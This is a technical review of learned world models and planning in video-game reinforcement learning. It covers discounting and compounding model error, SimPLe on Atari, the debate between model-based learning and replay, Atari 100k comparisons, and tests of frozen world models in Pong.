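# Learned World Models and Planning in Complex Video Games: Why Success Has Been Limited

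## Learned world models, planning, and what counts as success in a video game

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what an environment will do next. Given what has happened so far and an action, it outputs the next observation, or a compressed representation of it, and usually the reward. An agent can use these predictions to test moves before making them in the game. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from a company that builds such systems, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small models of reality. In 1990 Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, described Dyna, a family of programs that learn a world model while they act and use it to plan. Games are a natural place to try the idea because a computer can replay them with little computation and the score measures how well an agent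 has done.

### The loop between agent and game

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error. An agent repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a new observation and a numerical reward. Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, is a simple example. The agent controls the right paddle against a computer-controlled left one. It can stay still, move up or move down, each with or without pressing the fire button that puts the ball into play, which makes six actions. A point won gives a reward of 1 and a point lost gives −1. The first side to reach 21 wins, so the total reward for a game lies between −21 and 21. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the game to examine five world-model agents.

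The *state* is the complete description of the game at one moment. For an Atari console it is small: the 128 bytes of the machine's memory, as Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, point out. The *observation* is whatever reaches the agent, here the picture on the screen. The agent tries to maximise the *return*, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

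$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *RL Basics*, a set of Stanford course notes, gives 1/(1−γ) as the rough number of steps over which rewards still matter. With γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, and a Pong point 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a point now. With γ = 0.9 the same point counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of a point, so the agent has almost no reason to prepare for it.

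A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in a given situation. A *value function* estimates the return that will follow if the agent keeps to its policy. V(s) starts the count from a state, and Q(s, a) from a state and a particular first action. When the ball is flying toward the top corner and the paddle sits at the bottom, the value is already low, although the agent has not yet lost the point. The Bellman equation links the value at one moment to the value at the next, s′:

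$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma V^\pi(s') \,\right]$$

*Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to reinforcement learning explains that the value of a starting point is the reward there plus the value of wherever the agent lands next. Planning depends on this relationship because it lets an agent look a few steps ahead, then use a value estimate for the rest of the game.

In *model-free* learning, an agent learns a policy or a value function directly from play, without trying to predict the game. *Model-based* learning adds a model, which *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines as reversible access to the workings of the environment. An agent with a model can predict what follows from any state and action, in any order, and can return to the same state as often as it needs. A model-free agent that has moved its paddle down must continue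 from there. Some agents are given a model. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, planned with the rules of those games. In a video game, the agent usually has to learn the model from play.

The simplest learned model is a table of counts. For every state and action it records how often each next state followed:

$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s''} n(s,a,s'')}$$

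A table is impractical for Atari, where a typical game has millions of states and the agent sees most of them once or never. A neural network replaces the table because it can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. But it can be wrong in situations unlike any in its training data, a problem that a program with the game's rules doesn't have.

### Three uses of a learned model

The most obvious use of a learned world model is to search for good actions during play. The agent uses the model to try out sequences of actions from its current situation, scores each by adding the predicted rewards to an estimate of the final state's value, and takes the first action of the best sequence. Even Pong has about 60 million sequences of ten actions, so a planner has to choose which to try. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of possible futures and spends more effort on the promising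 branches. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short sequence, takes its first action, observes the real result and plans again. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that constant replanning limits the damage from wrong predictions.

An agent can also use its model to practice between games. Starting from a situation in the agent's stored experience, the policy picks an action, the model predicts what follows, and the two alternate for a short *rollout*. Reinforcement learning then improves the policy on these imagined steps as if they were real. During play, the policy acts without search. The Dreamer agent of Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, works this way, with 16-step rollouts and a value function to estimate the rewards beyond them. This method is vulnerable to accumulating errors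 because the model predicts each step from its own previous prediction. If it places the ball slightly too high at step three, every later step starts from the wrong place, and by step twelve a hit may have become a miss.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, call these two uses decision-time planning and background planning, and describe a trade-off between them. Decision-time planning, which searches during play, copes well with uncertainty and adapts quickly to new situations, but it may not look far enough ahead when rewards are rare or strategy is long-term. Background planning, which trains the agent on rollouts, needs less real experience, but it produces an ordinary policy that is as brittle in unfamiliar situations as one learned without a model. Many systems combine the two, using search to find better moves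 for the policy to copy and the policy to guide the search.

The remaining use of a world model is to learn a representation for the policy, which requires no rollouts. A network that predicts the next Pong screen must keep track of the ball's speed, so a policy that reads the network's internal state doesn't have to learn to track it separately. Researchers call this compact internal summary a *latent state*. Prediction alone does not guarantee a useful one. As an extreme case, Zhu describes an encoder that maps every history to the same constant, which makes the next latent state perfectly predictable but useless. Dreamer guards against this by also reconstructing the input from its latent state. An agent like Dreamer benefits from both practice in the model and the learned representation, so a high score alone does not show which was responsible.

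The line between model-based and model-free learning is also less clear than the names suggest. *Decision-time planning* normally means that the designers gave the agent a model to consult. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) investigates whether a family of agents called DRC, which have no such component, plan internally anyway. In comparing agents, this report calls an agent "model-based" only if it has an explicit model that someone trained or supplied.

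### A model for decisions and a video that a person can play

The phrase "world model" now covers very different things. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) contrasts a narrow meaning from reinforcement learning, a learned transition function plus a reward predictor, with a broader one that includes any general-purpose simulator. World Labs classifies these systems by their output. Renderers produce pixels for people to look at, simulators produce a faithful state that other programs can compute on, and planners produce actions. Genie 3, Google's system for generating a playable scene frame by frame from a user's input, is a renderer in this scheme.

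A person playing a scene generated by a world model is satisfied if it looks right and responds to the keys. An agent learning from the model needs it to respond correctly to bad actions as well as good ones, since the agent will try both, and it also needs a source of reward. The agent does not need attractive graphics, so a model that tracked two paddles and a ball as eight numbers could be an excellent world model of Pong.

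The most important distinction here is Zhu's, between models that take the current action as input and those that only continue a video. Models that only continue a video average over whatever the people in the recordings did. If such a model has seen only good Pong players, its paddle will tend to reach the ball in every continuation, so an agent could not learn from it that standing still loses the point. A world model meant for decisions should therefore be judged by whether an agent that searches or practises inside it plays the real game better, and picture quality is weak evidence of that.

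### What makes a video game harder than chess

Chess is the natural comparison because planning with a model has worked there for decades. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) compares it with Dota 2, a battle game between two teams of five that the agent OpenAI Five learned to play. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) gives the figures for StarCraft II, the strategy game that the agent AlphaStar played. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) measured how long a proficient human needs to make diamond tools in Minecraft, an open-ended game of mining and building.

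| Game | Choices at one step | Length | What the player sees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 35 legal moves | about 80 moves | the whole board | Berner and colleagues |
| Atari | at most 18 | varies by game | one screen | Hausknecht and Stone |
| Dota 2 | 8,000 to 80,000 | about 20,000 steps in 45 minutes | the map near its own side | Berner and colleagues |
| StarCraft II | about 10²⁶ | tens of thousands of time steps | units its own side can see | Vinyals and colleagues |
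| Minecraft | mouse and keyboard, 20 times a second | about 24,000 actions for diamond tools | the screen | *Video PreTraining (VPT)* |

A large action space makes search harder and leaves a learned model with too little data. According to *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a study of learning StarCraft II from recorded games, 10²⁶ possible actions make it almost impossible for any dataset to cover more than a small fraction of the combinations of state and action. The model has to guess at the rest, and a planner that compares many options will repeatedly encounter those guesses.

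Another difference is that the rules are not available. Berner and colleagues describe Dota 2's game logic as hundreds of thousands of lines of code, which the developer keeps changing. A video game player also starts from pixels, while a chess program starts from a list of pieces. Some famous systems avoided this difficulty, though. OpenAI Five read about 16,000 numbers per step straight from the game, partly because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed for training, and AlphaStar received a list of visible units.

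Games can also be *partially observable*, meaning the screen does not show everything that determines what happens next. Pong is a mild case, because a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Hausknecht and Stone deliberately made the problem worse by blanking the whole screen at random half of the time. A network with memory still played this flickering Pong well, although it saw only one frame at a time. In ordinary Atari games, designers usually handle the problem more simply, by showing the agent the last four frames together. Hausknecht and Stone report that none of the 49 games in a standard set stayed partially observable after that. Hamrick and colleagues disagree about at least Ms. Pacman, where a few frames cannot reveal when the ghosts will turn from edible to dangerous.

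In principle, as Zhu explains, an agent can handle hidden information by keeping a *belief* b, a probability for each possible state given everything it has seen and done so far. After an action a and a new observation o, it carries the old belief forward through the dynamics T and then weights each state s′ by how well that state fits o:

$$b_{\text{new}}(s') \;\propto\; P(o \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b_{\text{old}}(s)$$

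In flickering Pong, a model has to guess where the ball has gone during a few blank frames. In StarCraft II, most of the map is hidden, and the hidden part contains an opponent who is making decisions. Google DeepMind (2019) notes that players have to send out scouts to learn what the other side is building. A model that predicts the next few minutes has to predict both what the opponent will do and how much of it the agent will see.

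Planning is also harder when a game is fast or long. A chess player can think for minutes, but VPT's agent has to act every 50 milliseconds. Hamrick and colleagues allowed their tree search 50 simulated steps per decision in Atari, which at Minecraft's pace would leave one millisecond for each step. In long games, distant rewards have little influence on early decisions. With γ = 0.99, a reward 24,000 steps away is discounted to almost nothing. A 16-step rollout at 20 steps a second covers less than one second of play, so most of the foresight in a long game has to come from the value function, however good the model is.

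### Two yardsticks: final strength and strength per unit of experience

Raw scores from different games are not comparable, so researchers rescale them. The *human-normalized score* sets random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

If random play earns −20 in Pong and the reference human earns 15, an agent that averages 1 scores 60%. Scores can exceed 100%, and in a game where the human barely beats random play, the denominator is so small that a modest agent can score thousands of percent. An average over many games can therefore depend mostly on a few of them.

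*Final strength* is how well an agent plays at the end of training, however long that took. OpenAI Five, for example, trained for ten months with PPO, a standard model-free method, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions of Dota 2 by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. It played a reduced version of Dota 2 with 17 heroes instead of the full game's 117.

*Sample efficiency* is how well an agent plays after a fixed and usually small amount of real play. The standard test is Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games, about two hours of play per game. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) identifies sample efficiency as the practical merit of a well-trained world model, since the policy can practise inside the model. By contrast, a single training batch for OpenAI Five held one to three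 million time steps, ten to thirty times what Atari 100k allows for one game.

The measures can rank the same two agents in opposite order. When real play is scarce, a world model lets an agent get more practice from each step. But the policy learns to do well in the model, so it picks up the model's errors. A model-free agent avoids these errors and can keep improving as long as someone pays for more games, which is often affordable. Zhu points out that real-world practice is slow, costly and sometimes unsafe for a robot, while a video game can run on as many machines as a laboratory can rent. The advantage of world models therefore matters least in video games, where researchers most often test them.

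Step counts also leave out what an agent learns from human play, so they are not enough to compare agents trained on human data with agents that start from nothing. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, and that stage alone placed it above 84% of players. VPT learned from videos of people playing Minecraft.

### What "limited success" means

Learned world models have succeeded in some games, so the claim that their success has been limited is false as a general statement. Zidan and colleagues credit MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model and searches it, with superhuman play in several domains without access to their rules. World models also have a good record on sample efficiency, and several agents that use them do well on Atari 100k. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with the same training settings,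 and that it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data.

The claim that success has been limited holds only in a narrower form. The agents that reached the top in StarCraft II and Dota 2 learned without a world model. AlphaStar, which was rated above 99.8% of ranked StarCraft II players, learned through imitation and model-free reinforcement learning. No single agent with a learned world model plays many complex games well. Dreamer uses the same training settings across many tasks, but it trains a separate network from scratch for each one. Lu and colleagues also found that agents with strong Atari scores often contain models that work poorly as simulators when a new policy has to learn inside them, so a good score does not prove that the model is good.

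Few people have tried learned world models in the largest games, so the evidence from those games is weaker than it looks. Early in the OpenAI Five project, Berner and colleagues considered Q-learning, evolutionary strategies and other policy gradient methods as alternatives to PPO. None of these involves a learned model of Dota 2. OpenAI Five shows that an agent with enough computing power could beat the champions without a world model, but it doesn't show how well an agent with one would have played.

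When researchers have tried, an agent can fall short for different reasons. Its predictions may drift from what actually happens in the game, or there may be too many possible actions to search. It may forget what it saw ten minutes ago, or meet situations that were not in its training data. It may also play one game well but learn nothing that transfers to the next. These problems need different remedies, but they can't be distinguished by a final score.

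## Predicting the Atari screen: from video prediction to SimPLe

Planning worked in Atari games years before anyone had learned a good model of such a game. Researchers run these games in an *emulator*, a program that imitates the old console. An emulator can save and restore the state of a game, so a planner can use it as a perfect model, trying a move and then going back. Marc Bellemare and colleagues tested two search methods this way in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the standard research platform for Atari. One or the other beat the learning agents and simple baselines on 49 of 55 games. The searches struggled where rewards are rare, as in Montezuma's Revenge, and took about 15 seconds to choose each action.

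### Search with the emulator as the model

The better of the two methods was UCT, a common form of MCTS. Guo, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, compared it with DQN, DeepMind's model-free agent, which learns a Q function from the last four screens. UCT plays out many possible futures from the current state. At each state s and depth d, it tries the action with the highest value of

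$$\bar{G}(s,a,d) + \sqrt{\frac{\log n(s,d)}{n(s,a,d)}}$$

The first term is the average return that followed this action in earlier tries. The second is large when the action has been tried only a few times, so the search keeps checking neglected options. In most games Guo and colleagues allowed the search 10,000 simulated futures of up to 300 steps each, or up to three million steps per decision.

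UCT outscored DQN in all seven games that Guo and colleagues tried, with 18,850 points against 1,952 in Q\*bert and 2,354 against 581 in Space Invaders. UCT was far too slow for live play, so they trained a fast network to copy its choices, and this network beat DQN in every game but Pong. In Seaquest, a submarine game, a player earns a large reward for bringing six divers to the surface, but this takes longer than UCT could look ahead. UCT therefore didn't try to rescue divers, and the network copied this weakness.

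These results suggest that what was missing was a good learned model, but they overstate what such a model could achieve. The emulator's state can include the seed for the game's random numbers, so the search could predict events that look random to anyone watching the screen.

### Learning to predict the next frame

*Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh et al., 2015) presents networks that predict the next screen from recent screens and the player's action. One version compresses the last four frames into a list of numbers, changes that list according to the action, and expands the result into a picture. A second version reads one frame at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones. For each game, the training data was about 500,000 frames of play by a DQN agent that acted at random 30% of the time. The networks first learned to predict one step ahead,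 then three, then five, using their own predictions as input for the later steps.

Some of the predicted videos stayed plausible for hundreds of steps. To test whether the predictions were useful for play, Oh and colleagues had a trained DQN agent play from predicted frames alone, resetting the model to the real screen every n steps. When n was small, scores stayed close to normal. With 100 steps between resets, the agent still did much better than random play in three of five games.

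A comparison network that ignored the player's actions had only slightly higher average pixel error in most games, because the player's character covers a small part of the screen, but DQN scored much lower when it played from that network's long predictions. Pixel error is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is useful for choosing actions. Training on pixel error also does little to make a network draw small objects, such as the bullets in Space Invaders, which the models predicted badly.

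Oh and colleagues used their model to improve DQN's exploration by steering it toward the screens it had seen least often. This raised DQN's Q\*bert score from 3,876 to 8,238. But the model did not predict rewards, and nobody had yet used it to plan or to train a policy from scratch.

Two years later, Machado and colleagues reviewed the field in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) and reported "no clear demonstration of successful planning with a learned model" on the platform. They credited Oh and colleagues with models that looked accurate for up to 100 steps, but noted that nearly all successful planning had used the emulator. They attributed this to errors that compound after a small number of steps in learned models. In an early model of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, small mistakes appeared after 15 steps, and after 120 steps cars were vanishing.

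### How small errors grow

Suppose that at each step a model goes wrong with probability at most e, and that once it has gone wrong it never recovers. After t steps, the probability that it has gone wrong is at most te. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the model's expected reward at step t is off by at most te. Adding this up over a rollout of H steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,e \;=\; \frac{e\,H(H-1)}{2} \;\approx\; \frac{e H^2}{2}$$

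One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the model can make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps each mistake affects. With a discount factor γ, the same sum becomes γe/(1−γ)². This is the simulation lemma, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the error grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). Errors in predicting the reward matter less because each one affects only a single step.

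Suppose a model of a simplified ball game loses the ball with 1% probability at each step and never draws it again. The real game gives one point for every step the ball is in play, and the player never misses. In the model, the probability that the ball is still present after t steps is 0.99ᵗ.

| Rollout length | Ball still present at the end | True return | Error from the formula | Actual error |
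|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90% | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 50 steps | 61% | 50 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| 100 steps | 37% | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 200 steps | 13% | 200 | 199 | 113 |

A rollout five times as long, 50 steps instead of 10, has about 24 times the error. At 200 steps the formula is much too pessimistic, because it keeps adding probability after the total has passed 100%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, fixed this by tracking the share of rollouts that are still correct, which shrinks as (1−e)ᵗ. Their bound on the error in value is

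$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, this comes to about 50 out of a possible 100, where the older formula gives 99. The bound can't be improved, because a two-state example much like the lost ball reaches it exactly. Lobel and Parr also explain that the model's mistakes act like a lower discount factor. In the example, 0.99 becomes about 0.98, so an agent that learns in this model values future rewards as if its horizon were half as long.

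This is the worst case, and real models can recover. A model might drop the ball for two frames and then draw it again in the right place. Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a method that trains a model to recover from its own mistakes, and showed that this ability is more closely tied to good planning than one-step accuracy is. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that improvement has to come from changing what the model learns to do, because the bound cannot be tightened.

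The derivation also assumes that e holds everywhere in the game, but in practice researchers measure a model's error on data that an earlier policy collected. A second version of the lemma in the 2022 survey adds a penalty for the difference between that policy and the agent's current one. So a model can look accurate on recorded play and still fail once the agent improves and starts to play differently.

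### SimPLe: learning to play inside the predicted video

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning), the first system to learn a range of Atari games inside a learned model. The model takes the last four frames and an action, and predicts the next frame and the reward. For each pixel, it outputs a probability for each of 256 colour values.

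Four frames do not always determine the next one. In Kung Fu Master, the screen looks the same each time the player has beaten a group of opponents, but different opponents come next. A model that makes a single prediction tends to blur the possibilities together. SimPLe's model therefore includes random variables that represent what the past frames do not determine. During training, one extra network compresses the missing information from the true next frame into a string of bits, while another learns to predict those bits from earlier frames. When the model runs by itself, it samples the bits from this second network, so it draws one sharp group of opponents.

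Two other choices addressed problems that Oh and colleagues had run into. The training loss stops rewarding improvement on a pixel once the model gives the right colour more than 97% probability, which shifts training from the background to small objects like the ball in Pong. As training goes on, the model also receives more of its own predicted frames as input, so it learns to handle its own errors.

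Training alternates between the game and the model:

1. The agent plays 6,400 steps of the real game, at random the first time and with its latest policy after that.
2. The model trains on all the real play collected so far.
3. The policy trains inside the model with PPO, usually for 800,000 imagined steps.
4. The loop starts again, for 15 rounds in total.

Over the whole run, the agent plays 102,400 real steps and about 15.2 million imagined ones.

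### Short rollouts and their price

To limit compounding error, SimPLe restarts the model every 50 steps from a randomly chosen moment of real play. In the lost-ball example, four rollouts of 50 steps have a total error of about 42 points, while one rollout of 200 steps has an error of 113. Random restarts also let the agent practise late stages of the game without first playing through the early ones. When Kaiser and colleagues tried rollouts of 1,000 steps without random restarts in Seaquest, the results were much worse.

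The agent cannot see beyond the 50-step rollout, which covers about 3.3 seconds of Atari play because the agent repeats each action for four frames. Like Dreamer, SimPLe adds a value estimate at the end of each rollout, but the agent learns that estimate in the same flawed model. Every imagined situation is also within 50 steps of one the agent has really seen, so the model gives it little help in finding distant parts of a game.

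*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) derives a similar trade-off for rollouts of k steps that branch off from real states. The penalty for model error grows in proportion to k. A separate penalty, for how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, remains even when k is zero, so shorter rollouts cannot make up for old data.

In SimPLe's tests, rollout length mattered less than the theory might suggest. Rollouts of 25 steps did about as well as rollouts of 50, and rollouts of 100 did slightly worse. The choice of model architecture had a much bigger effect.

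### What SimPLe achieved

Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with PPO and with Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN. The table shows average scores from their tests, including Rainbow's scores after 100,000 and one million real steps.

| Game | Random | SimPLe, 100,000 steps | Rainbow, 100,000 steps | Rainbow, 1 million steps | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.4 | 12.8 | −19.5 | 20.6 | 15.0 |
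| Crazy Climber | 7,340 | 62,584 | 12,558 | 97,088 | 35,829 |
| Breakout | 0.9 | 16.4 | 3.3 | 38.7 | 30 |
| Freeway | 0 | 16.7 | 0.1 | 13.0 | 30 |
| Seaquest | 61 | 683 | 206 | 3,280 | 42,055 |
| Private Eye | 27 | 35 | 42 | 2,337 | 69,571 |

With so little real play, SimPLe was clearly ahead of this version of Rainbow in most games. In more than half of the 26, Rainbow needed at least twice as much real play to match it. But SimPLe's results varied a lot between runs. Its average score in Pong was 12.8 with a standard deviation of 17.2, so some runs won easily and others lost badly. Its human-normalized score was about 94% in Pong but under 2% in Seaquest. Kaiser and colleagues picked the 26 games because SimPLe or Rainbow could do better than random on them within 100,000 steps, so the average is weak evidence of how SimPLe would do on harder Atari games.

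SimPLe's advantage shrank with more data. It improved up to about 500,000 real steps, and by then PPO had caught up. Kaiser and colleagues concede that its final scores were lower overall than those of the best model-free agents.

The failures had several causes. Bullets in Atlantis and Battle Zone were so small that they tended to disappear from the model's predictions. In Private Eye, the model could not follow sudden jumps from one scene to another. In one failed Freeway run, the chicken learned to walk to the second lane and wait for a car to hit it. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that the policy had stopped exploring too early, so the model's training data never included a successful crossing. Other errors were harmless. The ball in Pong sometimes split in two, but the agent still learned to play.

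### The case for replaying real experience

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, argued that agents like SimPLe might not need a model at all. DQN and Rainbow already use *experience replay*: they store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. If a model were perfect and the agent only asked it about situations and actions it had already experienced, the model would return exactly what the stored data contains. An imperfect model should do no better, and it costs more to run. Van Hasselt and colleagues also proved, for a simple learning rule, that updates from uniformly replayed episodes are stable, while updates that start from stored states but use a model's predictions can diverge. The model may lead to states that the agent never updates directly, and their estimated values can then run away.

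They tested the argument by retuning Rainbow for small amounts of data, mainly by making it learn after every real step instead of every fourth. They also had it add up rewards over 20 steps, instead of 3, before relying on its value estimate. This version matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It learned from 3.2 million replayed steps, about a fifth as many as SimPLe's imagined steps. It beat SimPLe on 17 of 26 games in the first version of Kaiser and colleagues' results, but each method won 13 games when compared using their improved results.

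Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, reached the same 13–13 split with a different version of Rainbow and offered a simpler explanation. SimPLe's policy got about 126 times as many training steps per real step as it would have had without the model, while the baselines got no such increase. When Kielak let Rainbow update eight times per real step, it scored 25 to SimPLe's 16.7 in Freeway, the game where SimPLe's advantage had been largest. SimPLe kept a clear lead in Pong, 12.8 to 1.3, but a full SimPLe run took more than three weeks, while Kielak's agent finished within a day.

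### A game is already a fast simulator

Even if SimPLe had clearly won, it would have made little sense as a way to master Atari games, because its model runs far more slowly than the emulator. Kaiser and colleagues report that the model needs about 32 milliseconds per frame, while the real emulator takes about 0.4 milliseconds per step. Generating 15.2 million imagined steps takes more than five days of computing, while the emulator could produce as many real ones in a few hours. PPO needed only minutes of extra emulator time to catch up with SimPLe.

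Atari 100k is meant to test learning in settings where experience is hard to collect, such as training a robot or working with a human partner, so it limits the number of real steps. That is a sensible reason to do the research, but it doesn't help anyone who simply wants a strong player for a game that runs quickly on a computer. Even under this limit, SimPLe only tied with a tuned Rainbow, so it did not show a clear advantage.

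The replay argument applies only when the model predicts the results of what the agent has already done. A longer rollout can show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces* (2018) tested this by giving an agent a perfect model and 100 imagined steps for each real one. The agent could divide these into 100 one-step rollouts, one 100-step rollout, or something in between. One-step rollouts gave the worst results in every game and often did no better than extra updates on real data, while longer rollouts did significantly better than those updates.

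*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) argues that longer rollouts can help because they follow the agent's current policy, while its stored experience comes from older and usually worse ones. But longer rollouts help most when the model is accurate, and a learned model's errors compound as rollouts get longer. SimPLe's 50-step rollouts were long enough to produce new situations, but the model's errors and the computation needed to run it offset much of the benefit. Later world-model agents scored much higher on Atari 100k.

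Van Hasselt and colleagues suggested using learned models to plan at decision time, instead of treating their predictions as real experience. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent tries to take it and gets the data needed to correct the mistake. In a small maze, their agent needed fewer steps when it searched deeper. MuZero later used search in this way at a much larger scale, with a model that does not predict pixels.

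## Strong Atari agents with unreliable world models

Seven years after SimPLe, agents that train inside a learned model beat the reference human in about half of the 26 Atari 100k games, still with only two hours of play per game. The best model-free agents do about as well. Two 2026 studies tested the learned models separately from their agents and found that the models lose balls, miss points and simulate the games poorly.

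### Atari 100k in 2026

World-model agents on this benchmark repeat SimPLe's loop of playing the real game, training a model and practicing inside it. They differ mainly in what the model predicts. DreamerV3 predicts latent states with a recurrent network, and STORM and TWISTER do the same with a transformer. DIAMOND predicts the picture itself with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a frame appears. Simulus turns each screen into *tokens*, integers that each stand for a piece of the picture, and predicts the next screen's tokens.

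Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *M³*, introduced Simulus under that earlier name. Its policy gets an extra reward during practice for reaching situations the model does not yet understand. Four copies of the model's prediction layer learn from different parts of the data, and the bonus measures how much their predictions P₁ to P₄ disagree:

$$\text{bonus} = \mathcal{H}\!\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} P_i\right) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\mathcal{H}(P_i)$$

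Here H is entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is. If all four copies predict a fair coin flip, the two terms are equal and the bonus is zero, so the policy is not rewarded for seeking out random outcomes. Simulus also trains its model more often on the moments it predicted worst. Cohen and colleagues report that it was the first agent of its kind to reach a human-level median score without search during play.

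Scores vary widely from game to game. EASimulus, a Simulus variant from Peng, Li and colleagues' *From Observations to Events* (2026), had human-normalized scores of about 815% in Breakout and 3% in Seaquest. Many researchers therefore report the *interquartile mean* (IQM). They pool the human-normalized scores from all games and training runs, drop the top and bottom quarters, and average the rest.

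The leading model-free baseline is BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster), a Q-learning agent like DQN but with a much larger network that learns up to eight times per real step. It regularly resets some of its layers to avoid overfitting. BBF also learns to predict its own future latent states, which gives it some of the representation benefit of a world model, but it never generates rollouts. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five BBF networks into one agent, MeanQ-BBF, which averages their value estimates to reduce noise. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) presents another group of Q-networks, with a cap on the size of their value estimates. For the world-model agents, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared Simulus with older agents and with ITC,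 their own extension of it, in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*.

| Agent | Type | IQM | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | world model | 49% | Kim and colleagues |
| STORM | world model | 56% | Kim and colleagues |
| DIAMOND | world model | 64% | Kim and colleagues |
| Simulus | world model | 99% | Kim and colleagues |
| EASimulus | world model | 100% | Peng and colleagues |
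| ITC | world model | 109% | Kim and colleagues |
| MeanQ-BBF | model-free | 96% | Feigenbaum and colleagues |
| BBF | model-free | 105% | *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* |
| Capped Q-networks | model-free | 107% | *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* |

The top scores are too close to rank. Simulus scored 99% in Kim and colleagues' comparison but 91% when Peng and colleagues ran it. BBF scored 84% in Feigenbaum and colleagues' tests, where it was updated only twice per real step to save computing time. MeanQ-BBF beat that version by 12 points but took about eight times as much computation to train. The order also depends on which average is used, as BBF has a higher plain mean than EASimulus (225% against 182%). None of these comparisons includes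 agents that also search during play, such as EfficientZero.

*NASDAQ* (2026) reports mean scores of 91% and 93% for two other model-free Q-learning agents, against 125% for DreamerV3. But the best model-free agents match the best world-model agents, so learned models have no clear advantage even on this benchmark, which should favour them.

### Five frozen models of Pong

A high score might still mean that an agent has learned how the game works. Lu and colleagues tested this in Pong with DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM. They trained each agent once, got results close to the published ones, and then stopped updating its world model.

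In the first test, a separate PPO policy trained on real Pong played inside each frozen model for up to 512 steps. It chose an action from each generated frame, and the model generated the next one. DreamerV3's model lost the ball, and DIAMOND's lost the player's own paddle. In TWISTER's model, the ball bounced off the paddle in impossible ways, and in Simulus's, it reversed direction for no reason. STORM's model failed to respond properly to the player's actions. When each agent's own policy played in its own model, the game looked consistent, probably because the two had learned together and the policy kept to situations the model had been trained on.

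In the second test, a new policy learned from scratch inside the frozen model with the agent's usual method, then played 20 games of real Pong.

| Agent | What the model predicts | Model size (parameters) | Original agent | New policy from frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | latent states | 223 million | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | pixels | 10 million | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | latent states | 41 million | 17.7 | −13.3 |
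| Simulus | tokens | 17 million | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | latent states | 12 million | 18.7 | −21.0 |

STORM's new policy won no points in 20 games. DreamerV3's score fell the least, but its original agent was already losing. Larger models did not help, since the largest gave almost the worst result and the smallest gave the best.

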